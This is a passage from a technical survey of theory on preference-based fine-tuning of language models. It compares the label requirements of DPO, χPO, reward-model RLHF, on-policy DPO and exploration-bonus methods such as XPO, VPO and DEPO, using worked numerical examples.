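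Generalization can help DPO too. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues labelled pairs from only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, because it had learned the value of that response's features from the labelled pairs. When they repeated the experiment with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but it had no information about which ones were good.

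### An offline fix: changing the link function

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a direct method can work under single-policy coverage without generating any new responses. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with φ(z) = z + log z:

L_χ(π) = −Σ log σ( clip[ β φ(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β φ(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) ] ).

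Here rewards lie between 0 and R, and "clip" limits the difference to between −2R and 2R. The new function φ comes from adding a second penalty to the objective, the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties produces φ in place of the logarithm.

The extra z penalizes large density ratios more heavily. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response's implicit reward is 1 higher than that of another response whose probability has not changed. Under DPO, the policy must multiply the better response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while under χPO a factor of 8.8 is enough.

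The labelled pairs still contain no information about unseen responses, so the guarantee also assumes that, for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V. Some response must have a density ratio of 1 or less, because probabilities sum to one. Under χPO, no ratio can then exceed 1 + V/β, so a response that π_ref almost never gives remains rare. The same assumption under DPO allows ratios up to e^(V/β).

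The χ²-divergence is also a good measure of how unreliable the fitted reward is. If the mean squared error on pairs from π_ref is s², the average error on responses from π is at most about s√C_π, where C_π is the average of π/π_ref under π, or one plus twice the χ²-divergence. The penalty grows in proportion to C_π and the error only to its square root, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most about s²/β, however poorly the data cover π. This makes χPO a form of pessimism that needs no confidence set. To come within ε of the average reward of a policy π, it needs a number of labels on the order of

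V² · e^(4R) · C_π · log(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of policies in the class. This requires choosing β to suit C_π, which the learner doesn't know. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C_π² instead. The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline method.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses and two candidate reward functions. The learner gets 1,000 labelled pairs sampled from a reference policy. This policy gives a decent response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses once in 2,000 attempts, and one of these has reward 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time it gives a worthless response. In about 14% of datasets neither rare response appears, so the learner cannot tell from the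 labels which one is good. If it guesses wrong and β is about 0.03, DPO gives the rare response with reward 0 more than 99.9% of the time, and χPO gives it less than 2% of the time. The bad policy minimizes the DPO loss in this case, tied with a good one. A larger β would help DPO here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate problem on which DPO fails for every β.

In the χPO paper's summarization experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO had similar win rates (56.5% and 55.8%) at a standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With one pass at β = 0.005, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. The new link thus mattered most when weak regularization or long training left room for over-optimization.

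### How many labels does each approach need?

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares RLHF and DPO when rewards are linear in d_R features and the logarithms of policy probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. Leaving out coverage factors and the reward lost to regularization, the bounds on suboptimality with n preference labels are of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where β is the regularization strength. DPO's bound falls faster as n grows if β stays fixed, but a fixed β keeps the policy from reaching the highest reward. Choosing β to balance these effects gives DPO a bound of order √(d_P/n), so the comparison depends on the number of features. With d_R = 100, d_P = 10,000 and a million labels, the bounds are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, and DPO would need 100 times as many labels to match RLHF's bound.

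This advantage disappears if both methods use the same features. Shi, Song and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) that both methods then estimate the same weights and need the same number of labels. The different rates at equal dimension therefore come from how Nika and colleagues derived their bounds.

Direct methods can need more data when a model writes one token at a time, because a reward model scores the finished text, while a policy choosing an early token must also account for what is likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses in which the first token's direct contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. The policy's target combines this contribution with the behavior of π_ref and can depend on all d. The mean squared error of reward learning is of order k·log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least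 of order d/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 50, these rates imply that reward learning needs roughly one-twentieth as many labels. However, achieving the faster rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is computationally hard. The error bound for a more practical estimator falls only as 1/√n, and it is not smaller than d/n at the sample sizes for which the lower bound on DPO holds. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward when labels were scarce.

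With unlimited labels, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on what the reward and policy models can represent. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF is at least as good as DPO if the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain π*. In the reverse case, DPO is at least as good, because the reward model's error carries over to the RLHF policy. Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models.

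Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO with a restricted policy class lowers the average reward, even though π_ref covers every response equally. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Suppose nearly all the labels compare the responses with rewards 2 and 1. DPO fits that difference by setting θ close to 1/β, which also makes the best response less likely. At β = 1, the best response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose a negative θ. More labels in the same proportions would not help DPO, but equal numbers of labels on the three pairs would make its θ negative too.

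## How much does labelling responses from the current model save?

An on-policy learner collects most of its labels on responses from partly trained policies. These responses are more like the target policy's than the reference policy's responses are. Kim and colleagues prove that collecting labels this way can sharply reduce the number needed, without an exploration bonus or any change to the DPO loss.

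They study policies of the form

π_w(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp(⟨w, φ(x,a)⟩),

where φ(x,a) is a vector of d known features with length at most 1, and w is a weight vector with length at most R. The reference policy has w = 0. If the reward is linear with weights θ, the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized objective has weights w* = θ/β, and the learner's task is to find w*. R therefore limits how far the target can lie from the reference policy. It is not a reward range, though rewards for the same prompt can differ by at most 2βR.

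### Coverage around the target

A batch of comparisons is informative about w* only in directions in which the sampled responses differ. For a policy π, these directions appear in the feature covariance

V(π) = E[(φ(x,a) − φ̄(x)) (φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))ᵀ],

where φ̄(x) is the average feature vector of π's responses to prompt x. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from π, the matrix Σ used earlier for offline data is, on average, 2V(π). The coverage of π* by π is the smallest number C such that

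uᵀ V(π*) u ≤ C · uᵀ V(π) u for every direction u.

In the child's question at β = 0.25, the reference policy covers π* with a covariance-based coefficient of C ≈ 2.3, although the largest density ratio is 17.7. C is smaller because π* gives response *a* 88% of the time, so its responses vary little.

The sampling policy changes during training, so the proof needs a coverage bound for every policy that might come up. The local coverage C(ρ) is the worst coverage of π* by any policy whose weights lie within distance ρ of w*. It equals 1 at ρ = 0 and never exceeds e^(2ρ). If distance is the sum of absolute differences between weights, C(ρ) is about e^ρ for unrelated responses and a nearly uniform target, or about 1,097 at ρ = 7.

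### The cost of a fixed sampler

An offline learner's coverage stays at its initial value, C(R), throughout data collection. Kim and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a learner limited to pairs from π_ref needs on the order of C(R)/ε² labels to estimate w* within ε. The bound applies to any way of processing the labels, including reward modelling, DPO and pessimism.

The construction has one common response and d rare ones. With R = 7 and d = 10, the reference policy gives the common response 97.5% of the time and each rare response about once in 400 attempts. The target policy gives all eleven about equally often. Only one pair in 200 contains any particular rare response, so most labels provide no information about it. The proof shifts the weights of half the rare responses slightly up and the other half slightly down. The choice of which weights to raise affects the label probabilities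 only for pairs that contain a rare response, so each label provides very little evidence about which pattern of shifts is true. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that with too few labels every estimator picks the wrong pattern at least half the time.

Not every reference policy covers the target this poorly. If another model generated the dataset, that model's coverage matters instead of π_ref's, so learning from offline data can require far fewer labels when that model is close to the target.

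### How one batch improves the next

In each round, the on-policy algorithm obtains labels for n pairs from the current policy and minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone, with the reference policy fixed at π_ref. Suppose the current weights w_k are within ρ_k of w*. The proof bounds the next distance ρ_(k+1) in three steps.

On pairs from the current policy, the fit's predicted win probabilities have a mean squared error of at most about 4d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds however poor the current policy is.

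Next, the proof converts errors in win probabilities into errors in reward differences by dividing by the slope of the logistic function. For squared errors, this costs a factor of about e^(4βR). The mean squared error in the reward differences equals

2β² · (w_(k+1) − w*)ᵀ V(π_k) (w_(k+1) − w*),

because two independent draws differ, in mean square, by twice their variance.

Finally, coverage turns this guarantee on the current policy's responses into a guarantee on the target's. Replacing V(π_k) with V(π*) costs a factor of at most C(ρ_k). If the target's features have variance at least λ in every direction, dividing by λ then gives the squared distance between the weights. With Euclidean distance, the result is

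ρ_(k+1)² = A · C(ρ_k)/n, where A = 52 · e^(4βR) · d · ln(9βRn/δ) / (λβ²).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if ρ_(k+1) is no larger than R or 1/(2β). A smaller ρ_k means a smaller C(ρ_k), which makes ρ_(k+1) smaller still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

To see how quickly it works, take β = 1/R and ignore the other constants, so that A is simply R². With R = 7, C(ρ) = e^ρ and 4,400 labels per round, the bound evolves like this:

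| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 33 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.11 |

The four rounds use 17,600 labels. If all of them were on pairs from the reference policy, the same formula would give a distance of 1.75.

Progress stops near 0.11 because coverage can't fall below 1. The remaining error comes from noise in the labels, and only a larger batch reduces it. In general, if the square root of C(ρ) is a convex function of ρ, a batch size that halves the distance in the first round also halves it in every later round, until the distance reaches a floor of order R/√n.

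### Total cost

The floor falls to ε when n is about R²/ε², and the first round makes progress only when n exceeds about C(R). The number of rounds is of order ln(R/ε), because the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. Writing C for C(R), Kim and colleagues state the total as the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), up to constants and logarithms. For C = 1,000 and R = 7, the formulas give:

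| ε | Offline: C/ε² | On-policy: C · ln(R/ε) | On-policy: R²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 4,200 | 4,900 |
| 0.02 | 2,500,000 | 5,900 | 122,500 |

At ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about 100,000 labels and the on-policy learner needs about 5,000, which is the larger of the two terms in its bound. These figures ignore constants, so they show only how the bounds scale.

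Kim and colleagues describe the result as an exponential separation in overhead, the factor that multiplies C. At ε = 0.1 this factor is 100 offline and about 4 on-policy. The ratio of total offline to on-policy labels stops growing as ε shrinks, because the on-policy total then also grows as 1/ε². This ratio is about 20 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, and in these formulas it levels off at C/R².

The offline column is probably too low. The lower-bound proof uses labels generated with β = 1, while the on-policy total uses β near 1/R. With β = 1/R in both, the same difference in weights changes the label probabilities less, and the lower bound grows by a factor of R². The saving would then level off at C.

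The ε in these bounds is a distance between weight vectors. Kim and colleagues show that the KL divergence from π* is at most the square of this distance, and the shortfall in J is β times that divergence. At β = 1/7, a distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.0014, so a target of ε = 0.1 is much stricter than a target shortfall of 0.1.

### Large batches at the start and the end

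Equal batches use more labels than necessary. In the example with C(ρ) = e^ρ, halving the distance from ρ takes 49 · e^ρ/(ρ/2)² labels. The first halving, from 7, takes 4,400 labels, but the next three take only about 530, 370 and 610. The number depends mainly on coverage at large distances and on label noise at small ones, so it is lowest in between. A final batch of 7,600 labels brings the distance down to 0.1, for a total of about 13,500. Equal batches take five rounds of 5,500 labels, or 27,500, to reach the same distance.

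Kim and colleagues prove that this saving holds more generally. If C(ρ) grows faster than ρ² at large distances, the batches can shrink geometrically until the distance is of order 1, after which one large batch is enough. The total sample size is then of order C + R²/ε², without the logarithm multiplying C. The number of rounds falls from order ln(R/ε) to order ln R.

### What the guarantee requires

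Both learners still need about C labels to get started. With smaller batches, the bound on the distance after the first round is no better than R, so the recursion makes no progress. In the example, the theorem gives no guarantee for 17 rounds of 1,000 labels, although they use almost as many labels as four rounds of 4,400. The theorem therefore supports updating after large batches but gives no guarantee for updating after every label. If the reference policy almost never gives the best response, C can be so large that on-policy sampling is impractical without deliberate exploration.

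The 1/ε² term also remains, because label noise would cause it even if the learner could sample from π* itself. On-policy sampling removes the factor C from this term.

The constants are very large. With d = 10, λ = 0.1 and β = 1/R, the factor 52 · e⁴ · d/λ is about 284,000, and the logarithm multiplies this by more than 20. With C = 1,000, the theorem would therefore require batches of several billion labels, whereas training zephyr-7b-beta used 62,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the theorem does not prove any saving at C = 1,000, only that a saving must appear once C is large enough and ε small enough. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of about d, and it is not known whether an on-policy method can close that gap.

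Rewards must also be bounded. Choosing β near 1/R keeps reward differences below about 2. With β = 0.1 and R = 50, differences could reach 10 and e^(4βR) would be about 485 million. Kim and colleagues show that on-policy DPO can still beat offline DPO without this bound, but only for β below about 1/4 and ε far below e^(−2βR).

The assumption about λ is harder to satisfy when training changes the policy a lot. In the child's question, the smallest variance of the target's features in any direction is 0.12 at β = 1 but 0.0034 at β = 0.25, because the target policy then almost never gives the incorrect response c and its responses hardly vary in correctness. The required batch size is proportional to 1/λ, so this change alone increases it about 34 times. Part of that increase comes from the proof, which requires accurate weights even in directions where the target's responses hardly differ.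 Kim and colleagues avoid the dependence on both λ and C by mixing on-policy responses with a precomputed set of comparisons, which gives a two-round algorithm.

The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains π*. If it doesn't, the bound gains an error term. Kim and colleagues observe gains from on-policy DPO in language-model experiments, but *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues) reports that on-policy data is not always best for DPO.

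### How the sampler affects the speed of optimization

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study a different question, how many gradient steps DPO needs if every gradient is exact. They prove that sampling pairs uniformly gives linear convergence, where each step multiplies the error by a constant less than one, and that their online sampler gives quadratic convergence, where the new error is proportional to the square of the old one. For example, starting from an error of 0.5, halving the error at each step takes 19 steps to bring it below one in a million, while squaring it at each step takes five.

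The form of the gradient explains how a sampler can make this difference. Suppose a pair has true reward difference Δ and DPO's implicit reward is off by a small amount e. The pair's contribution to the gradient is roughly its sampling frequency times σ′(Δ) · e, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. That slope is 0.25 at Δ = 0 but only 0.007 at Δ = 5. Under uniform sampling, a step size that corrects close pairs leaves most of the error on lopsided pairs. If the sampling frequency is instead proportional to

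1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ),

the slopes cancel. When every response has its own parameter, one step of the right size then removes the whole first-order error and leaves terms of order e². The learner doesn't know Δ, but it can use its current estimate, and this is why the sampler has to change during training. The constant 2 corresponds to uniformly chosen pairs, and the exponentials to pairs that match a high-reward response with a low-reward one.

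This result does not give a number of labels, because an exact gradient requires the true win probability of every sampled pair, which no finite set of labels provides. With real labels, the noise would bring back the 1/ε² term. Kim and colleagues also object that the analysis gives every response to every prompt its own parameter, which is unrealistic for language models. Uniform sampling makes little sense for them either, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

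### When sampling changes the result

In both analyses the sampler affects how fast the learner approaches π*, not which policy it approaches. This depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If the model holds and the sampler covers every response, π* minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited labels, whichever policy generated the pairs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show how fragile this is. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited labels its solution is

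π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η · W(a)),

where W(a) is the probability that a beats a response drawn from the sampling policy. Changing the sampler changes W. For any number of responses above two, there are preferences with a consistent ranking from best to worst under which the choice of sampler can put the best response in any position except last.

On-policy sampling makes W depend on the policy the learner has just trained. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90% of the time. If the current policy always gives a, response c has the highest W. With η = 10 and a uniform reference policy, the next policy gives c about 98% of the time. Response b then has the highest W, and after that a does again, so the policy keeps cycling however many labels the learner collects. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such oscillations can occur when sampling is highly on-policy and updates are aggressive,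 and identify settings that guarantee convergence. They find similar behaviour in DPO.

Even under the Bradley–Terry model, an iterative method can miss π* if it replaces the reference policy after each round. Kim and colleagues point out that K exact updates of this kind produce a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β), which concentrates on the highest-reward response as K grows. In the child's question, four such rounds at β = 1 produce the β = 0.25 solution, so the average reward rises but the effective regularization is only a quarter as strong as intended. Kim and colleagues' on-policy DPO avoids this by sampling from the latest policy while keeping π_ref in the loss.

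## When must the learner explore deliberately, and how do exploration bonuses work?

On-policy sampling helps only if good responses appear in the data. In the child's question, the reference policy gives the best response once in twenty attempts. Passive exploration samples from the current policy with no bonus for uncertainty, so it takes about ten rounds on average to include that response in a labelled pair. If the best response is far rarer, the learner may use its whole budget without ever seeing it.

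### How long passive exploration can fail

Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen with a single prompt and only two possible responses. For any sufficiently small β, they construct a reference policy for which online DPO, with constant probability, remains at least 1/8 short of optimal for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This works out to 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline DPO and versions of online DPO that label large batches fail in the same way.

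An example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a common response has reward 0.5 and a rare one has reward 1, and the reference policy gives the rare one with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). A policy that always gives the rare response incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/p) = 1/8, so its J is 0.875, against about 0.5 for the reference policy. But ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds of two responses each draw only 1/p responses in total, and the chance that none of them is the rare one is about 37%. In that case, every label compares the common response with itself, so the DPO loss is the same for all policies and gives the learner no reason to move away from π_ref.

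Kim and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy DPO is consistent with this, because it also requires an exponentially large batch size here. With stronger regularization, the problem becomes less severe, and greedy sampling then has its own guarantees.

This example is hard because both responses must come from the current policy. A learner free to submit any pair would compare the two responses in the first round. The better one wins 62% of the time, so a majority vote over 100 labels identifies it with probability at least 95%, for any value of β. But a language model has too many possible responses to list, so the learner must change what its policy generates to see new ones.

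### XPO: lowering the probability of reference responses

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, differs from online DPO in two ways. In each round t, the learner draws one response from the current policy π_t and a second response, ã_t, from π_ref, and an annotator labels the pair. The next policy then minimizes

L(π) + α · Σ log π(ã_i|x_i),

where L is the DPO loss on all the pairs so far, the sum runs over all the responses that came from π_ref, and α sets the strength of exploration. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the best policy it has produced, which it can identify using validation data.

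The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gave. This may look like a crude push towards novelty, but it is a form of optimism. Let V(x) = β log Z(x), which is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on prompt x. The closed-form solution then gives

β log π*(a|x) = β log π_ref(a|x) + r(x,a) − V(x)

for every response a. Any other policy fits the same equation with its own implied rewards and its own implied V. If two policies imply the same reward for a reference response, the one that gives this response a lower probability implies a higher V. So among policies that fit the labels equally well, the bonus selects the one under which the best achievable value is highest.

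In the child's question at β = 0.25, suppose the labels so far compare only the textbook paragraph b with the wrong answer c. Two policies remain plausible, and they differ in the reward they imply for the simple explanation a:

| Implied reward of a | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Implied V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.967 | 0.030 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.113 | 0.0036 | 1.28 |

The ratio of π(b) to π(c) is the same in both rows, so the DPO loss is the same. The second policy gives b and c each about 8.5 times less probability, so XPO chooses it for any α above zero. Its next response is a with probability 0.88. If a is good, the learner has already found the better policy. If a is bad, it will lose comparisons, which raises the second policy's DPO loss until XPO chooses the first policy instead.

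### What the XPO theorem guarantees

The proof starts from an identity. Let e(a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − r(x,a) be the error of a policy's implicit reward. Then, for any policy π,

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π(a|x) − log π*(a|x)] + E_π[e(a)] − E_ref[e(a)],

where E_ref and E_π average over responses from π_ref and π. The bonus controls the first term, which is negative when π gives reference responses less probability than π* does. The other two terms are the error in the predicted reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref. XPO labels exactly such pairs, and this is why its second response comes from π_ref. Another fixed sampling policy would also work, but drawing both responses from π_t can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small.

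The learner has labels on responses from earlier policies, while the identity involves the responses of the newest one. The proof therefore needs a limit on how often a new policy can move to responses that earlier policies rarely gave. Xie and colleagues use the coverability of the policy class Π,

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max π(a|x)/μ(a|x),

where the maximum runs over all policies in Π, all prompts and all responses. This is global coverage under the best possible data distribution μ, which the learner does not have to know. With one prompt, C_cov equals the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. It is at most 2 when there are two responses, and for the two policies in the table it is 0.883 + 0.967 + 0.030 = 1.88.

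The theorem assumes that Π contains π*, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that log(π/π_ref) never exceeds V_max/β in size for any policy in Π. With a suitable α and probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of XPO is then at most a constant times

(V_max + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T ).

Leaving out logarithms of T, the number of labels for a shortfall of ε is of order

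(V_max + R)² · e^(4R) · C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

The factor e^(4R) is about 55 at R = 1, 3,000 at R = 2 and 490 million at R = 5. It plays the same role as κ² in the offline bounds. Xie and colleagues point out that all earlier guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model contain such a factor. The dependence on V_max is only polynomial, and for policies that are linear in the features before normalization, V_max is usually at most about R.

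XPO's sample bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β). For two responses with V_max = R = 1 and a target of ε = 1/8, it gives about 28,000 labels regardless of β, ignoring constants and logarithms. Online DPO can need more than 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. At β = 0.02, the lower bound for online DPO is 260 rounds, so the theorem shows no advantage for XPO.

C_cov could still be exponentially large. The assumptions only limit it to exp(V_max/β) or the number of possible responses, whichever is smaller. If a class contains, for every possible response, a policy that always gives that response, C_cov equals the number of responses. XPO's bound therefore depends on a property of the policy class rather than on the coverage of one particular reference policy, and the improvement is large only if policies in the class overlap or share structure.

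### VPO: adding the best achievable value to the reward fit

Two other groups published almost the same bonus within a week of XPO in May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward model instead of the policy. Their method, VPO, picks the reward r that minimizes

ℓ(r) − α · J*(r),

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels and J*(r) is the highest KL-regularized value that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. A reward function that fits the labels slightly worse can win if it allows a much better policy.

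Because the labels leave the absolute level of reward open, the learner could raise J* without limit by adding a constant to every reward. Cen and colleagues prevent this by considering only rewards that average zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. If π_r is the best policy for r, averaging the logarithm of the closed-form solution over responses from π_cal gives

J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ log π_r(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x) ].

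With the usual DPO substitution, the objective becomes the DPO loss plus αβ · E_cal[log π(a|x)]. If π_cal is the reference policy, the added term is XPO's bonus up to the scale of α.

The regret bound is much weaker for small β. For rewards linear in d features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most W, Cen and colleagues prove that with high probability

Regret(T) ≤ exp(2W + W/β) · √(D · d · T)

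up to constants and logarithms, where D is the largest value of π_cal/π_ref. The growth with √T matches standard results for learning from numerical rewards. Converting the bound into a number of labels squares the exponential. At W = 1 this contributes a factor of about 400 when β = 1 and 26 billion when β = 0.1. Since this is only an upper bound, VPO may do better, but it draws both responses from the current policy, the design that can fail for XPO.

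Cen and colleagues also simulated a problem with ten responses, averaging over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly more cumulative regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run, as one would expect if early exploration improves later choices.

Changing the sign of the bonus gives the offline version of VPO mentioned earlier, which minimizes ℓ(r) + α · J*(r). Because ℓ is convex in r, and J is linear in r and concave in π, the resulting policy also solves

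max over π of min over r of [ J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α ].

This is the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, but it uses a penalty for poor fit instead of a confidence set. With N labels and α = √N, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N. The bound depends on the coverage of both π* and the policy the algorithm returns, so it is not a pure single-policy guarantee.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) derives the same loss in a third way. Its method, SELM, removes the free constant by measuring every reward relative to the average reward of π_ref's responses. The practical version splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, one for each iteration. For every prompt, the reference model generates a new response, a ranking model ranks it with the two existing ones, and training uses the best and worst of the three. The trained model then becomes the reference for the next iteration.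 As with other methods that replace π_ref, repeated updates weaken the effective KL regularization.

### Can a bonus reward familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a bonus of the form J*(r) does not, in general, produce optimism. Under KL regularization, they replace r with β log(π/π_ref). The best achievable value then becomes

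β · log E_ref[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] = β · log 1 = 0

for every policy, so the bonus has no effect.

This result depends on how the free constant in the reward is set. The substitution chooses the constant for each prompt that makes V zero, so an optimistic learner can no longer compare candidates by their V. VPO and SELM instead set the constant using the average reward under another policy (π_cal in VPO), so V can still differ between candidates. Assuming that this average is zero is harmless, because a constant shift can make any reward average zero under any fixed policy. But Li and colleagues object that VPO in practice uses rejected responses in place of π_cal. Those responses change during training, while the regret theorem requires π_cal to be fixed in advance.

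The objection is stronger when a different divergence replaces the KL penalty. With the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the same derivation produces a bonus proportional to E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which is XPO's term with the opposite sign. This bonus is largest when π equals π_ref, so maximizing it pulls the policy back to responses the reference policy already gives. Li and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad family of divergences.

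One proposed test for any bonus uses its derivative with respect to π(a|x), which measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of a response. The derivative should fall as past sampling of the response increases, with π_ref standing in for past sampling. XPO's bonus is −E_ref[log π(a|x)], and its derivative is −π_ref(a|x)/π(a|x). This derivative falls as π_ref(a|x) increases, so the bonus pushes down hardest on responses that π_ref gives often and passes the test.

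Their remedy, the general exploratory bonus, lets the reward inside J* depend on π_ref as well, to cancel the pull of the divergence. If f is the function that defines the divergence, the bonus becomes

β · E_ref[ u · f′(u) − f(u) ],

where u can be any function of π(a|x) that decreases as π(a|x) rises and stays above a threshold set by the divergence. Under ordinary KL regularization this reduces, up to constants, to β · E_ref[u]. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the bonus that XPO and SELM use, and another choice gives VPO's. The criticism therefore applies to the general derivation and not to these three algorithms as people run them.

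Other choices of u change how strongly the bonus lowers the probability of each reference response. For a small relative change in π(a|x), the bonuses −π, −log π and 1/π push a reference response down with strengths π, 1 and 1/π. For a response with probability 0.01, these strengths are 0.01, 1 and 100. The bonus −π therefore acts mainly on responses that the policy still gives often, and 1/π acts mainly on those it now almost never gives. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones.

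Their theorem establishes the sign of a derivative but doesn't bound the number of labels. π_ref also becomes a less accurate proxy for past sampling over time. After many rounds, the learner may have hundreds of labels on a response that π_ref almost never gives, but the test would still treat it as unexplored.

### A bonus that depends on the labelled pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the uncertainty from the comparisons collected so far. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and let M_t = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ, where the sum covers all labelled pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty about the reward difference of a new pair is

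b_t = w_t · √( zᵀ M_t⁻¹ z ),

where w_t sets the width of the confidence interval. With λ = 1 and z of length 1, this is w_t if no labelled pair differs in the direction of z, and a tenth of that after 99 labels on pairs that differ in exactly that direction. Their method, DEPO, adds to the log-likelihood a bonus proportional to the average of σ(β · m + b_t), where β · m is the difference between the implicit rewards of a response from the current policy and one from a separate sampling policy. This is an upper limit on the probability that the current policy's response wins.

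The guarantee concerns preference regret, which adds up shortfalls in win probability instead of reward. If the true weights have length at most S, the exploration part of the bound is of order e^(O(S)) · d√T. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that depends on the diversity of the data. If the expected value of zzᵀ has no eigenvalue below γ, this part becomes

e^(O(S)) · √d · ( √(T/γ) + 1/γ² ).

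Under the paper's own assumptions, the second bound can improve on the first only in constants and logarithms, even with perfectly diverse data, although the paper presents it as an improvement. Feature differences have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of that matrix add up to at most 1. This means γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √d · √(T/γ) is therefore at least d√T.

The practical algorithm also differs from the one analysed in the theorem. It takes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model, compresses them to 512 dimensions and rescales b_t by a typical past value. To avoid generating extra responses, it evaluates the bonus only on pairs it has already labelled. For those pairs, b_t does not depend on the policy, so it can change each pair's weight in training but cannot directly draw the policy towards a response outside the data. The collected pairs nevertheless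 covered the feature space somewhat more evenly than XPO's, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, compared with 75% for XPO.

### When the learner can reach responses only by sampling

All these bonuses are designed to save labels, but a learner also has to generate the responses and solve the training problem. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses these requirements separately. Its learner cannot look through a list of possible responses, and discovers a response and its features only by sampling from a policy. The paper counts both the responses the learner generates and those it sends for evaluation. The evaluations are numerical rewards in the main analysis, though the main algorithm extends to preference labels.

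The policies have the form π_θ(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩/β), with d features. Let C be the density-ratio coverage of π* by the base model π_ref. Online DPO can need on the order of C evaluations. For a fixed reward range, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² evaluations, however poorly the base model covers the best responses.

Generating responses is different. Foster and colleagues prove that, with rewards that differ by at most 1, any algorithm must either evaluate at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of them of order

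min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C ).

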